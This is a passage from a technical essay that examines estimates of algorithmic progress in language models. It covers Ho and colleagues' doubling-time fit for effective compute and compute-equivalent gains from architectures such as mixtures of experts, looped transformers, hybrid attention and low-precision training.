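The multipliers grow exponentially at the yearly rates g_N and g_D, so a model's publication date determines both. The subscript b marks the coefficients that differ by benchmark. The exponents and growth rates are the same for all three benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss, E, out of the equation because their data gave poor estimates of it and including it hardly changed the doubling time. When they included it, the doubling time was 8.8 months. However, the fitted E was zero for WikiText-103 and slightly below zero for WikiText-2, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. The check therefore shows little about how a realistic E would affect the doubling time.

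Moving the multipliers out of the denominators gives the form that the researchers actually fitted:

L = (A_b/N^α)·e^(−s_N·t) + (B_b/D^β)·e^(−s_D·t),

with s_N = α·g_N and s_D = β·g_D. Here s_N is the rate at which the parameter term shrinks each year for a model of fixed size, and s_D is the equivalent rate for the data term. The fit estimates these two yearly terms and the two exponents. To get confidence intervals, Ho and colleagues used the bootstrap, which means that they drew 100 random samples from their own dataset and refitted the equation to each.

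| Constant | March 2024 (95% interval) | Published version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α, parameter exponent | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| β, data exponent | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| s_N, yearly term for parameters | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| s_D, yearly term for data | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |

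### From yearly terms to a doubling time

Effective parameters grow at the rate g_N = s_N/α, so they double every (α/s_N)·ln 2 years. Effective data double every (β/s_D)·ln 2 years. The two growth rates add, so effective compute doubles every

T = ln 2 / (s_N/α + s_D/β) years.

With the March estimates, s_N/α is 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 per year, and s_D/β is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 per year. The sum is 0.96, which gives a doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The difference from the reported 8.4 months could arise because the reported figure is a median over the resampled datasets, or because the constants are rounded. A doubling time of 8.4 months corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

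By these estimates, about 94 percent of the growth in effective compute comes from effective data. Effective data double every nine months, while effective parameters take almost 12 years to double. In the published version, the contribution of effective parameters is slightly negative.

Several variations on the fit gave similar doubling times. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave 8.0 months, and modelling the correlation between models from the same paper gave 8.1. Pooling the ten versions of the equation that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Ho and colleagues also let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was faster after the change for every year they tried, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. Fitting the equation to non-transformers alone gave 8.8 months, but with an interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months,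 which is too wide to be informative.

The researchers also estimated progress without a scaling law, by picking a level of performance and tracing how much compute later models used to reach it. The doubling times were 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 at the level of Gopher. The range is wide because each trend is based on a handful of models, but it includes the main estimate.

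The yearly terms capture anything that lowered test loss over time, including some changes other than better training. Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of algorithmic progress lowered perplexity by about 10 percent. In one earlier case, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30 percent. In another, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of fixed size lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. The researchers argue that such differences mostly add noise, because evaluation practice cannot plausibly have improved enough to give 10 percent every year. Longer context windows are harder to dismiss as noise, because they grew steadily over the period. The researchers roughly estimate that their yearly effect was 10 to 60 percent as large as that of algorithmic progress. Much of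 that is probably real progress, since longer contexts needed better algorithms, but a multiplier on parameters or data is an odd way to describe it.

### The 22,000-fold gain and the share due to scaling

Extrapolating the pooled doubling time from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute had grown about a million-fold, so effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth.

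Small differences in the doubling time produce very large differences in the gain over nine years. A doubling time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400, while the corrected 6.1 months gives about 210,000. The ends of the 95 percent interval give about 190 and 17 million. The 22,000 is therefore a rough central value, and the fit is not precise enough to justify two significant figures.

The researchers called their extrapolation naive. No model in their dataset matched another with 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. They thought this unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 was likely to have trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute, but they accepted that it made the figure less reliable. They also warned that some innovations stop helping as models grow, while others help only large models. For example, they calculated that switching from Kaplan and colleagues'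 rule for splitting compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gave a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The published version reduces these gains to 1.25 and 1.6. They concluded that their work was not compelling evidence that modern methods could make a very small model perform like a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues later tested this directly and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

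Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much more parameters, more data and better use of each contributed to actual improvements in perplexity. The method adds these factors in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers the predicted perplexity. Algorithms accounted for 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, 19 percent between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and only 5 percent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2. Across all the pairs, algorithms contributed roughly 5 to 40 percent and scaling the rest.

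These shares are mostly below the 42 percent that algorithms contribute to the growth of effective compute. This is partly because nearly all algorithmic progress in the fit acts through effective data, which has a smaller exponent than effective parameters. Ten times as many effective parameters would shrink the parameter term by 14 percent, while ten times as much effective data would shrink the data term by only 9 percent. A large multiplier on data can therefore produce a modest drop in loss.

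### Why the fit cannot separate the two multipliers

Neither yearly term in the March version, s_N or s_D, is statistically distinguishable from zero. Their combined effect is clearer, because resampled datasets that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other. The sum of the two was positive in 95.2 percent of 1,000 resampled datasets.

The equation shows why this happens. Let P be the size of a model's parameter term and Q the size of its data term. If N and D stay fixed, a year of progress lowers the loss by about

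s_N·P + s_D·Q.

If P and Q were equal for every model, the data would determine only the sum of s_N and s_D. Estimating them separately requires models of similar date whose P and Q differ greatly. Such models are rare under the fitted constants, because the exponents are so small that even large differences in scale leave the two terms nearly equal. For the smallest model and dataset in the collection, at the reference date, the terms on WikiText-103 are about 2.5 and 2.2 nats. Making both the model and the dataset a thousand times larger reduces the terms to about 1.6 each.

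The uncertainty about the split also affects the total, because the formula for the doubling time divides each yearly term by a different exponent. If the exponents stay fixed and the two yearly terms add up to 0.040, as in the March estimates, effective compute would double every 8.3 months with all the progress in the data term, every 14.1 months with all of it in the parameter term, and every 10.5 months with an even split. Since P and Q are about equal, all three splits give nearly the same yearly fall in loss.

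Ho and colleagues also fitted the equation with only one multiplier, and the results confirm the problem. They compared the fits by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits an equation to all the models except one, predicts that model's loss, and repeats this for every model. The average squared error was 0.0486 with both multipliers, 0.0487 with only a data multiplier and 0.0493 with only a parameter multiplier. In the published version, the parameter multiplier alone did slightly better than the data multiplier.

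The split also depends on what counts as data. In the main fit, D is the number of tokens in the training set, however many times the model passes over them. Hoffmann and colleagues' law instead counts every token processed during training, including repeats. The difference matters for older models, some of which made hundreds of passes over a small dataset. The definition of D also affects what a doubling of effective compute means, because 6ND gives the operations used in training only if D counts every token processed. If D is the dataset size, the estimated savings apply to physical compute only if the number of passes stays the same.

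Ho and colleagues repeated the fit twice, measuring data first as tokens processed and then in a way that counts each further pass over the same data for less. Many papers do not report the number of passes, so they either dropped those models (about 90 in the March version and 100 in the published one) or assumed a single pass. The table gives the doubling time of effective compute in months, with 95 percent intervals.

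| Measure of data | March 2024 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens processed | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens processed, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing value for repeats | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing value, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

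With tokens processed and no assumed passes, the yearly term for parameters turns negative in both versions. The March estimates are −0.069 for parameters, with an exponent of 0.135, and 0.075 for data, with an exponent of 0.024. Taken literally, they mean that each year, for a model of fixed size, effective parameters shrank by 40 percent while effective data grew 23-fold. It is implausible that language models got steadily worse at using their parameters. The fitted data multiplier is far too large, and the parameter multiplier is too low to compensate. The interval for the parameter term still includes zero.

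Ho and colleagues chose the size of the training set for simplicity, and considered the March results consistent with one another. The intervals overlap, but the median doubling times in the published version range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, which correspond to gains of 130-fold and 4-fold per year.

The main fit therefore does not show that progress came from better data and hardly at all from better architectures. Even a reliable estimate of q_D would not show this, because q_D would rise whether the text became cleaner or algorithms learned more from the same text. Ho and colleagues note that their model cannot distinguish these two cases.

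### Testing other forms of progress

Ho and colleagues tried several forms of the equation besides the one with multipliers. Progress might shrink both error terms by the same percentage (the neutral form) or change the exponents. They tested 15 forms, each with six strengths of a penalty on large constants, for a total of 90 candidates. They also fitted a few forms only for comparison, including one with no algorithmic progress and one that replaces N and D with total compute. The table shows the lowest cross-validation error that each main form reached at any penalty strength.

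| Form of the equation | March 2024 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers on N and D (the chosen form) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| The same, with separate rates of progress for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Neutral progress | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| Multipliers, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Multipliers, with exponents that change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
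| Exponents that change over time, no multipliers | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| No progress, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| Multiplier on total compute only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

An error of 0.0486 means that predictions are typically off by 0.22 nats, or about two years of progress at the estimated 10 percent fall in perplexity a year. The comparison gives good evidence that loss fell over time for reasons other than scale. It gives much weaker evidence about the form of the improvement, because the errors of the forms with multipliers differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

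Ho and colleagues chose their form over the best-scoring one because it uses two fewer constants and gives a single rate of progress for all benchmarks. They had three reasons for concluding that changes in the exponents had been negligible. In the March results, an equation that changed only the exponents, without multipliers, predicted no better than one that assumed no progress. The constants that control how fast the exponents change were only about 0.001 to 0.01. And when the equation allowed both kinds of progress, the multipliers accounted for most of the estimated progress.

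With the corrected data in the published version, the comparison no longer favours constant exponents. The error is 0.0468 for the chosen form, 0.0438 when transformers have their own exponents, and 0.0461 when exponents change over time. The text of the paper still describes the chosen form as outperforming both alternatives. The improvements are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so they don't establish that transformers have higher exponents.

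The test of exponents that change over time has a further problem. Ho and colleagues wrote the changing parameter exponent as

α(Y) = α_0 + r·log Y,

and used the same form for data. They define Y as the year but don't specify whether they rescaled it before taking the logarithm. If Y is the calendar year, log Y barely changes, rising from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023. With r = 0.01, the exponent would rise by only 0.00005 in 11 years. A rise of 0.01 would need r to be about 1.8, and α_0 would have to fall to about −14 to keep the exponent at a sensible level. The penalty on large constants discourages exactly such values. An equation like this would behave almost as if its exponents were fixed, and its failure to beat the no-progress equation would say little about real changes in the exponents.

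The published errors are consistent with this explanation. Without a penalty, the form in which only the exponents change has an error of 0.0514, well below the 0.0645 of the no-progress equation. Even the weakest penalty raises its error to 0.0639. In the March version, the unpenalised form did no better than the penalised ones, but fitting procedures can easily miss a solution that requires two very large constants of opposite sign.

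If Y instead counts years from around the start of the dataset, the test has more power, but the fitted values of r are not negligible. Log Y would rise by about 2.4 between the first year and the eleventh, so r = 0.01 would raise an exponent by 0.024, more than half the fitted data exponent of 0.040. Under either definition of Y, the small values of r are poor evidence that the exponents stayed constant. A better test would replace log Y with the number of years since a stated date and include an estimate of the smallest change in the exponents detectable from the data.

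The compute-only equation had by far the largest error in the March version, and Ho and colleagues gave good theoretical reasons for rejecting it. It treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equivalent to a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. Real models also split compute between parameters and data in ratios that span more than five orders of magnitude. The equation gave an implausibly small exponent of 0.004 and a doubling time of one to five months.

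But the compute-only equation's error of 0.72 probably reflects a failed fit. The chosen form explained about 91 percent of the variance in loss with an error of 0.0486, so the total variance is about 0.54. An equation with an error of 0.72 does worse than predicting the average loss for every model. After the corrections, the compute-only equation's error was 0.055, lower than for either equation without progress. The published text still describes it as far worse than all the others, which is no longer true. The theoretical objections still apply, but the historical data do not rule the equation out as decisively as the March figure suggested.

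### How small exponents produce large gains

Along the compute-optimal frontier, Ho and colleagues' exponents give αβ/(α + β) = 0.025, compared with 0.15 for Hoffmann and colleagues' law. With the smaller value, doubling compute lowers the loss by only 1.7 percent, so matching even a small improvement in loss takes a great deal of compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut loss by 4.6 percent, equivalent to a 7.2-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that would be about a fifth of all algorithmic progress since 2014, or nearly two years of it. In the published version of their paper, they raised the estimates to a 5.4 percent cut and a 9.6-fold gain, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5 for the gain.

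The 1.36-fold gain that Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents give for a 4.6 percent cut in loss is too low for a fair comparison. The 4.6 percent is a share of the whole loss, but in their law only the part above the floor can shrink, so the same fall in nats is a larger percentage of that part.

At a loss of 3.0 nats, roughly the level of Megatron-LM in the dataset, a 4.6 percent cut is 0.138 nats. With a floor of 1.69, the reducible loss is 1.31, so the transformer would have cut it by 10.5 percent. The gain in compute is then

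(1 − 0.105)^−6.5, or about 2.1.

At a loss of 2.1, near the level of Gopher, the same calculation gives 5.8. The missing floor explains part of the disagreement for the strongest models but leaves a large gap for the weaker ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the floor of 1.69 comes from a different dataset and tokenizer. But they show that if there is a floor, a constant percentage cut in total loss cannot be a scale-invariant gain, because the cut is worth more compute the closer a model is to the floor.

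The headline doubling time depends on the exponents in the same way. Keeping the March yearly terms and substituting Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents gives

T = ln 2 / (0.004/0.34 + 0.036/0.28),

or 4.9 years instead of 8.7 months. Allowing for the floor as before shortens this to 2.2 years at a loss of 3.0, and to about a year at a loss of 2.1. A proper refit would also change the yearly terms, because steeper exponents would attribute more of the historical improvement to scaling and leave less for the date to explain.

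Ho and colleagues suggest that their exponents are small because of the range of models in the dataset. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, and over much of this range, the laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes. Ho and colleagues gave little weight to the missing floor as an explanation, because adding one barely changed the exponents. But the fitted floor was close to zero, so this result does not rule out that omitting a realistic floor biased the exponents. Whitfill suspects that selection bias also contributes, because labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

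In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 retrospective essay, the 2024 study's first author calls the evidence on the pace of progress "pretty shoddy". Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but this also covers improvements in training after pretraining, which the study left out. The exponents are still too uncertain for a historical fit to narrow this range much. Controlled experiments can narrow it because they change the architecture or the data while holding the rest of the training recipe fixed.

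## Architecture and training changes as multipliers on model size

In controlled experiments, most single changes to a language model's architecture or training help less than doubling its compute would. The main exception is the mixture of experts, with estimated gains equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2 to more than 7. Some gains act like a constant multiplier on parameters, while others vary with model size, the amount of data or text length. Multiplying gains measured separately can also overstate their combined effect.

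### Reading a gain off two curves

Researchers estimate a new method's multiplier by training models of several sizes with and without the method, then fitting a curve of loss against compute to each group. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the horizontal gap between the curves at a given loss represents the gain.

*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) is a typical example. It concerns the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, and makes this vector wider than the layers themselves. The experiments covered six architectures at five sizes, from 70 million to 626 million parameters. Each fitted curve had the form

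L = 2.101 + A·(C/10^20)^−a,

with the same floor for every architecture but separate values of A and a. To reach a loss of 3.00, the standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the version with a doubled stream. Since the exponents can differ, the gap may be larger or smaller at another loss.

A single reported gain can hide a trend across model sizes. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares related designs at four model sizes, calculates the gain at each size from the baseline's fitted curve, and averages the four results. Gains of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 would give the same average as a constant 1.25, but extrapolating them would give a much larger gain for a model a thousand times bigger.

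The procedure is the same for a new optimiser, where tuning is often the main difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, when each step used more than 128 text sequences. They also cite work in which the right settings closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, the usual choice for transformers. Part of an optimiser's measured gain may therefore come from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline.

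### When the gain belongs to parameters

Parameters and data usually grow together along a compute scaling curve, so a horizontal gap between two curves does not show which of them the new method uses more efficiently. To attribute the gain to parameters, researchers have to vary the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D separately. If the method multiplies effective parameters by a constant q_N, a new model with N parameters should reach the same loss as an old one with q_N·N parameters whenever both train on the same number of tokens.

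Even a genuine parameter multiplier can be worth less in compute than it appears, because the new architecture may do more work with each parameter. Suppose training takes 6kND operations instead of 6ND, so that k is the cost per parameter relative to a dense transformer. With N′ = q_N·N and D′ = q_D·D as before, the old recipe would need 6N′D′ operations, so the compute-equivalent gain becomes

q_N·q_D/k.

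Looped transformers have a parameter multiplier above 1 and a compute gain below 1. A looped model passes text through the same block of layers several times, which saves parameters but not operations. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes at six compute budgets between 4.6 × 10^17 and 2.2 × 10^19 operations. They defined effective parameters as

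N_eff = N_once + r^φ·N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters outside the loop, N_rec counts those inside it, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, each extra pass would be as good as a fresh set of layers, and if φ were 0 it would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. With four passes, the looped block does the work of 1.9 times as many parameters but costs four times as much to run.

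In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, so q_N is 1.41. But the looped model takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion parameters, which makes k about 2.4. The compute-equivalent gain is 1.41/2.4, or roughly 0.6, so looping saves memory but needs more training compute to reach the same performance.

For a given number of passes and arrangement of layers, this multiplier is the same at every model width. One test supports extending it to larger budgets. At about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiments, a model with four passes had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the ordinary model, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 nats found at smaller budgets.

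Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted the standard scaling law to each architecture separately. The parameter exponent was 0.251 for the ordinary model and 0.191 for the one with four passes. But a joint law with the same exponents for all four architectures fitted almost as well, with 6 constants instead of 20. The separate exponents were poorly determined because each architecture's runs covered a different range of N and D, so a difference in exponents between two separate fits is weak evidence against a constant multiplier.

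φ can also show where an improvement comes from. Schwethelm and colleagues tested a common shortcut that computes the training corrections only for the last few passes. It lowered the loss, but φ fell to 0.38, so each pass contributed less and the gain came from elsewhere in training. Adding parallel residual streams between passes also lowered the loss, but it raised φ to 0.65, so this change did make the looped parameters more effective.

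### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces some of a transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model's total parameter count includes every expert, while its active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Using the total as N in C ≈ 6ND would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of 27.

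The active parameter count gives roughly the right number of operations but underestimates how good the model is, while the total count usually overestimates it. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves parameters out of the compute formula and uses C = M·D, where M is the number of operations per token. Its measure of progress, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one.

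In their main test, both parameter counts give the same gain. They trained a mixture with 17.5 billion total and 0.855 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss. If N counts active parameters, the mixture's multiplier is at least 6.1/0.855, or 7.1, and k is 1. If N counts total parameters, the multiplier is 0.35 and k is 0.049, because each token uses about 5 percent of the network. Dividing 0.35 by 0.049 again gives 7.1. A sparse model's multiplier therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which parameters N counts.

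*An early formula for effective parameters.* Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including dense ones, with up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. With N for the active parameters and Ê for a slightly adjusted number of experts, they fitted

log L = a·log N + b·log Ê + c·log N·log Ê + d.

"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" adjusts its scaling law so that the benefit of extra experts levels off. It then solves for the size of the dense model that would have the same loss, and calls this the effective parameter count. For example, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matched a dense model with 55 million.

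The term with c makes the multiplier depend on model size. If c were zero, adding experts would multiply effective parameters by the same factor for every model. For all three routing methods c was positive, so the multiplier shrinks as N grows. With the constants for the best method and 64 experts, it is about 4.6 for 100 million active parameters, 3.1 for a billion and 2.1 for 10 billion. Clark and colleagues calculated that it would reach 1 at 937 billion, after which extra experts would no longer help. For the other two methods, they put this point at about 85 billion.

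Clark and colleagues warned that these numbers apply only to models trained on 130 billion tokens, the amount they used at every size. With 64 experts and one expert per token, each expert is trained on only about 2 billion of those tokens, whatever its size. Bigger experts are therefore increasingly short of data, which may explain much of the decline. They expected the cutoff to rise with more training tokens.

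Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend in a study of over 300 models, with the gain of sparse models over dense ones growing with the compute budget. They increased the number of tokens with the budget and varied the share of experts active for each token from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent, keeping the operations per token fixed. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations, the loss fell as the share shrank. The size of the experts mattered less. Splitting them into smaller ones helped up to a point and then hurt, and the best size was nearly the same at every budget.

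The two studies are compatible if the multiplier depends on both N and D. Making the model larger with the same data lowers the multiplier, while increasing both together can raise it. The studies also differ in routing method and expert design, so data may not fully explain the difference in their results. But a forecaster who applied a constant from either study at another scale would be wrong in a predictable direction.

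Tian and colleagues combined their results into a formula in which the gain is a power of the active share, with an exponent that depends on compute. They fitted it to gains below 6, and it predicted gains above 6 well. For 10^22 operations and an active share of 3.1 percent, the formula predicted a gain of more than 7, which the comparison with the 6.1-billion-parameter model tested. One pair of models cannot establish how fast the gain grows, but it supports a large gain outside the range of the original experiments. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports using the formula to design a series of models with up to a trillion parameters, each with about 3.5 percent of its experts active.

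The best split between model size and data is separate evidence that the gain acts mainly as a multiplier on parameters, since a higher q_N shifts that split towards smaller models trained on more text. In the fits by Tian and colleagues, with a training budget of 3 × 10^20 operations, a mixture-of-experts model with 7.8 percent of its experts active should use about 37 percent fewer operations per token than a dense model and train on 60 percent more tokens. Under the standard formula, that shift corresponds to a parameter multiplier of about 2.8.

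Other estimates of the gain from mixtures of experts differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed comparisons at equal compute, most of them with older designs, and settled on a factor of at most 2. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, chose about 7, based on how much faster an early mixture-of-experts model trained than a dense model with the same operations per token. They also calculated a gain of 11 for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B from the chip-hours each took to train, but acknowledge that this comparison includes differences in hardware and in other algorithms. Much of the remaining disagreement could come from sparsity and scale, since the newer designs activate a far smaller share of their experts. If so, there may be no single correct figure.

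### New attention mechanisms

In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on every earlier token in its context. The cost of these comparisons depends on the length of the context, and 6ND leaves it out. *Hierarchical Residuals* counts training compute as

C = D·(6N + 12·l·s·d),

where l is the number of layers, s is the context length in tokens and d is the width of the layers. A standard transformer has about 12·l·d² parameters, so the extra term is s/(6d) times as large as 6N. For a model of width 4,096, attention adds about 17 percent to the operations at a context of 4,096 tokens, but more than five times the original amount at 131,072. A cheaper form of attention therefore has a larger compute gain with longer contexts, even if its effect on loss stays the same.

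Several recent designs replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a fixed-size summary from token to token. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use three such layers for every full-attention layer. They compared this hybrid with full attention in mixture-of-experts models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, trained on 39 to 128 billion tokens. Full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss. Since the context was only 4,096 tokens long, the reduction in attention compute can explain only part of this difference.

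The comparison may underestimate the gain, because the researchers tuned the settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid. The budgets span only a factor of about nine, which is too narrow to show whether the 1.16 multiplier is constant. *Kimi Linear* also reports much faster text generation with long contexts, a benefit that a multiplier on training compute does not include.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at a larger scale in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the old model's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. These savings are equivalent to multipliers of 1.54 and 1.96, so the architecture's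 multiplier depends on the measure used.

A saving in tokens could reflect either a data multiplier or a parameter multiplier. Suppose the old model reached a given loss after 6 trillion tokens and the new one reached it after 3.9 trillion. Under the 2022 constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, either a data multiplier of 1.54 or a parameter multiplier of about 1.26 would explain the result. The two multipliers would give different gains for a larger model or a longer run. In smaller controlled experiments, Merrill and colleagues also found that the hybrid made better use of tokens, which fits a data multiplier better. If that explanation is right, an improvement in architecture appears in q_D, as Solow's warning about factor-augmenting progress would suggest.

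The advantage of a recurrent design may also depend on how long training lasts. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent network, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. At equal compute, xLSTM consistently had the lower loss. But *Complex KDA* (2026), which fits a separate law to each of several architectures, reports that the advantage of recurrent and hybrid models over the transformer declined when small models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. A constant parameter multiplier would not produce this pattern. The fits alone would be a poor guide to the decline, because the fitted exponents did not clearly show it and substituting a lower loss floor from another study changed some of them.

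Some improvements to attention show no gain by this method. FlashAttention speeds up attention by reorganising how a chip moves data during the calculation. It gives the same result and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, does not change the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1 if researchers count operations, and more than 1 if they count hours or money. Sanderson and colleagues include FlashAttention among algorithmic advances, so their total covers a kind of progress that a strict operation count leaves out.

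### Numerical precision and model shape

Storing numbers with fewer bits makes training cheaper and the model slightly worse. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, described the damage as a loss of effective parameters. For a model that trains with P bits per parameter, they used

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where γ is a fitted constant, with similar factors for the other numbers in the calculation. If γ were 2.5 bits, the multiplier would be 0.96 at 8 bits and 0.80 at 4 bits. It depends on the precision but not on N, D or C. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, likewise found that low precision and the removal of individual connections both act as constant multipliers on model size.

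These multipliers are below 1, so low precision looks harmful when compute means the number of operations. But each operation uses fewer resources at low precision. Kumar and colleagues assumed that resource use is proportional to the number of bits, and under that assumption the best precision was around 7 or 8 bits at any budget.

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding the parameters after training instead adds a separate penalty, which grows with the number of training tokens for a model of fixed size. If a small model trains for long enough, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of the extra data, so no constant multiplier describes the effect of rounding. Developers can limit the penalty by letting the model adapt to low precision before training ends. Kimi (2026) does this with Kimi K3, whose parameters use a 4-bit format from the first stage of fine-tuning onward.

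A network's balance of width and depth seems to matter less over a broad range. Kaplan and colleagues compared a transformer of 6 wide layers with one of 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters, and the two models' losses were within 3 percent. In their law, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, so even a 3 percent reduction in loss is equivalent to using about 1.5 times as many parameters. Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models performed about equally well with 20 to 50 percent of their operations in attention.

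But the best shape can change with scale. *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) let the best width, depth and inner-layer size of image transformers each grow as a different power of compute. A network of about 400 million parameters with the derived shape outperformed a conventional one with about a billion. The multiplier from such a rule, relative to a design with fixed proportions, depends on compute, whereas the gain from Chen and colleagues' deeper and narrower language models was nearly constant.

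### Why separate gains may not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested several well-known changes on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They altered one component at a time, tried at least three learning rates for each version, and compared the compute needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
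|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GELU as the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | Less than 1.05 |
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm as the method of normalising | 1.09 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimiser | 1.67 |

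They then reversed four components at once (the non-linear step, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) to recreate an early transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. In the comparison with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

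Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, and nearly all of that error comes from the four changes within the transformer. The prediction of 21.7 is 3.55 for those changes times about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the early transformer. The measured gains imply almost the same factor for that step, 7.9/1.33, or about 5.9.

The shortfall may also be smaller than a factor of 2.7. The measured gains come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the estimates for most single changes come from individual training runs at one size. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual runs would give a gain of 2.7 for the four changes together and 5.9 for the comparison with the LSTM. A combined gain of 2.7 is lower than the predicted 3.55 by a factor of only 1.3. This comparison is probably fairer, although it depends on fewer runs. There is therefore reasonable evidence that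 the gains don't multiply, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain, and all the evidence comes from very small models.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting. For example, if two changes double efficiency together but do nothing alone, removing either one halves efficiency. Each change then appears to have a gain of 2, and multiplying these gains predicts a total of 4 instead of the actual 2.

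Individual gains can also understate the total. Suppose two changes solve the same problem and either one is enough to double efficiency. Removing only one has no effect, so each appears to have a gain of 1, but removing both halves efficiency. If the researchers had instead added each change separately to the old recipe, both errors would have been reversed. A component's multiplier therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and there is no general correction for converting individual gains into a total.

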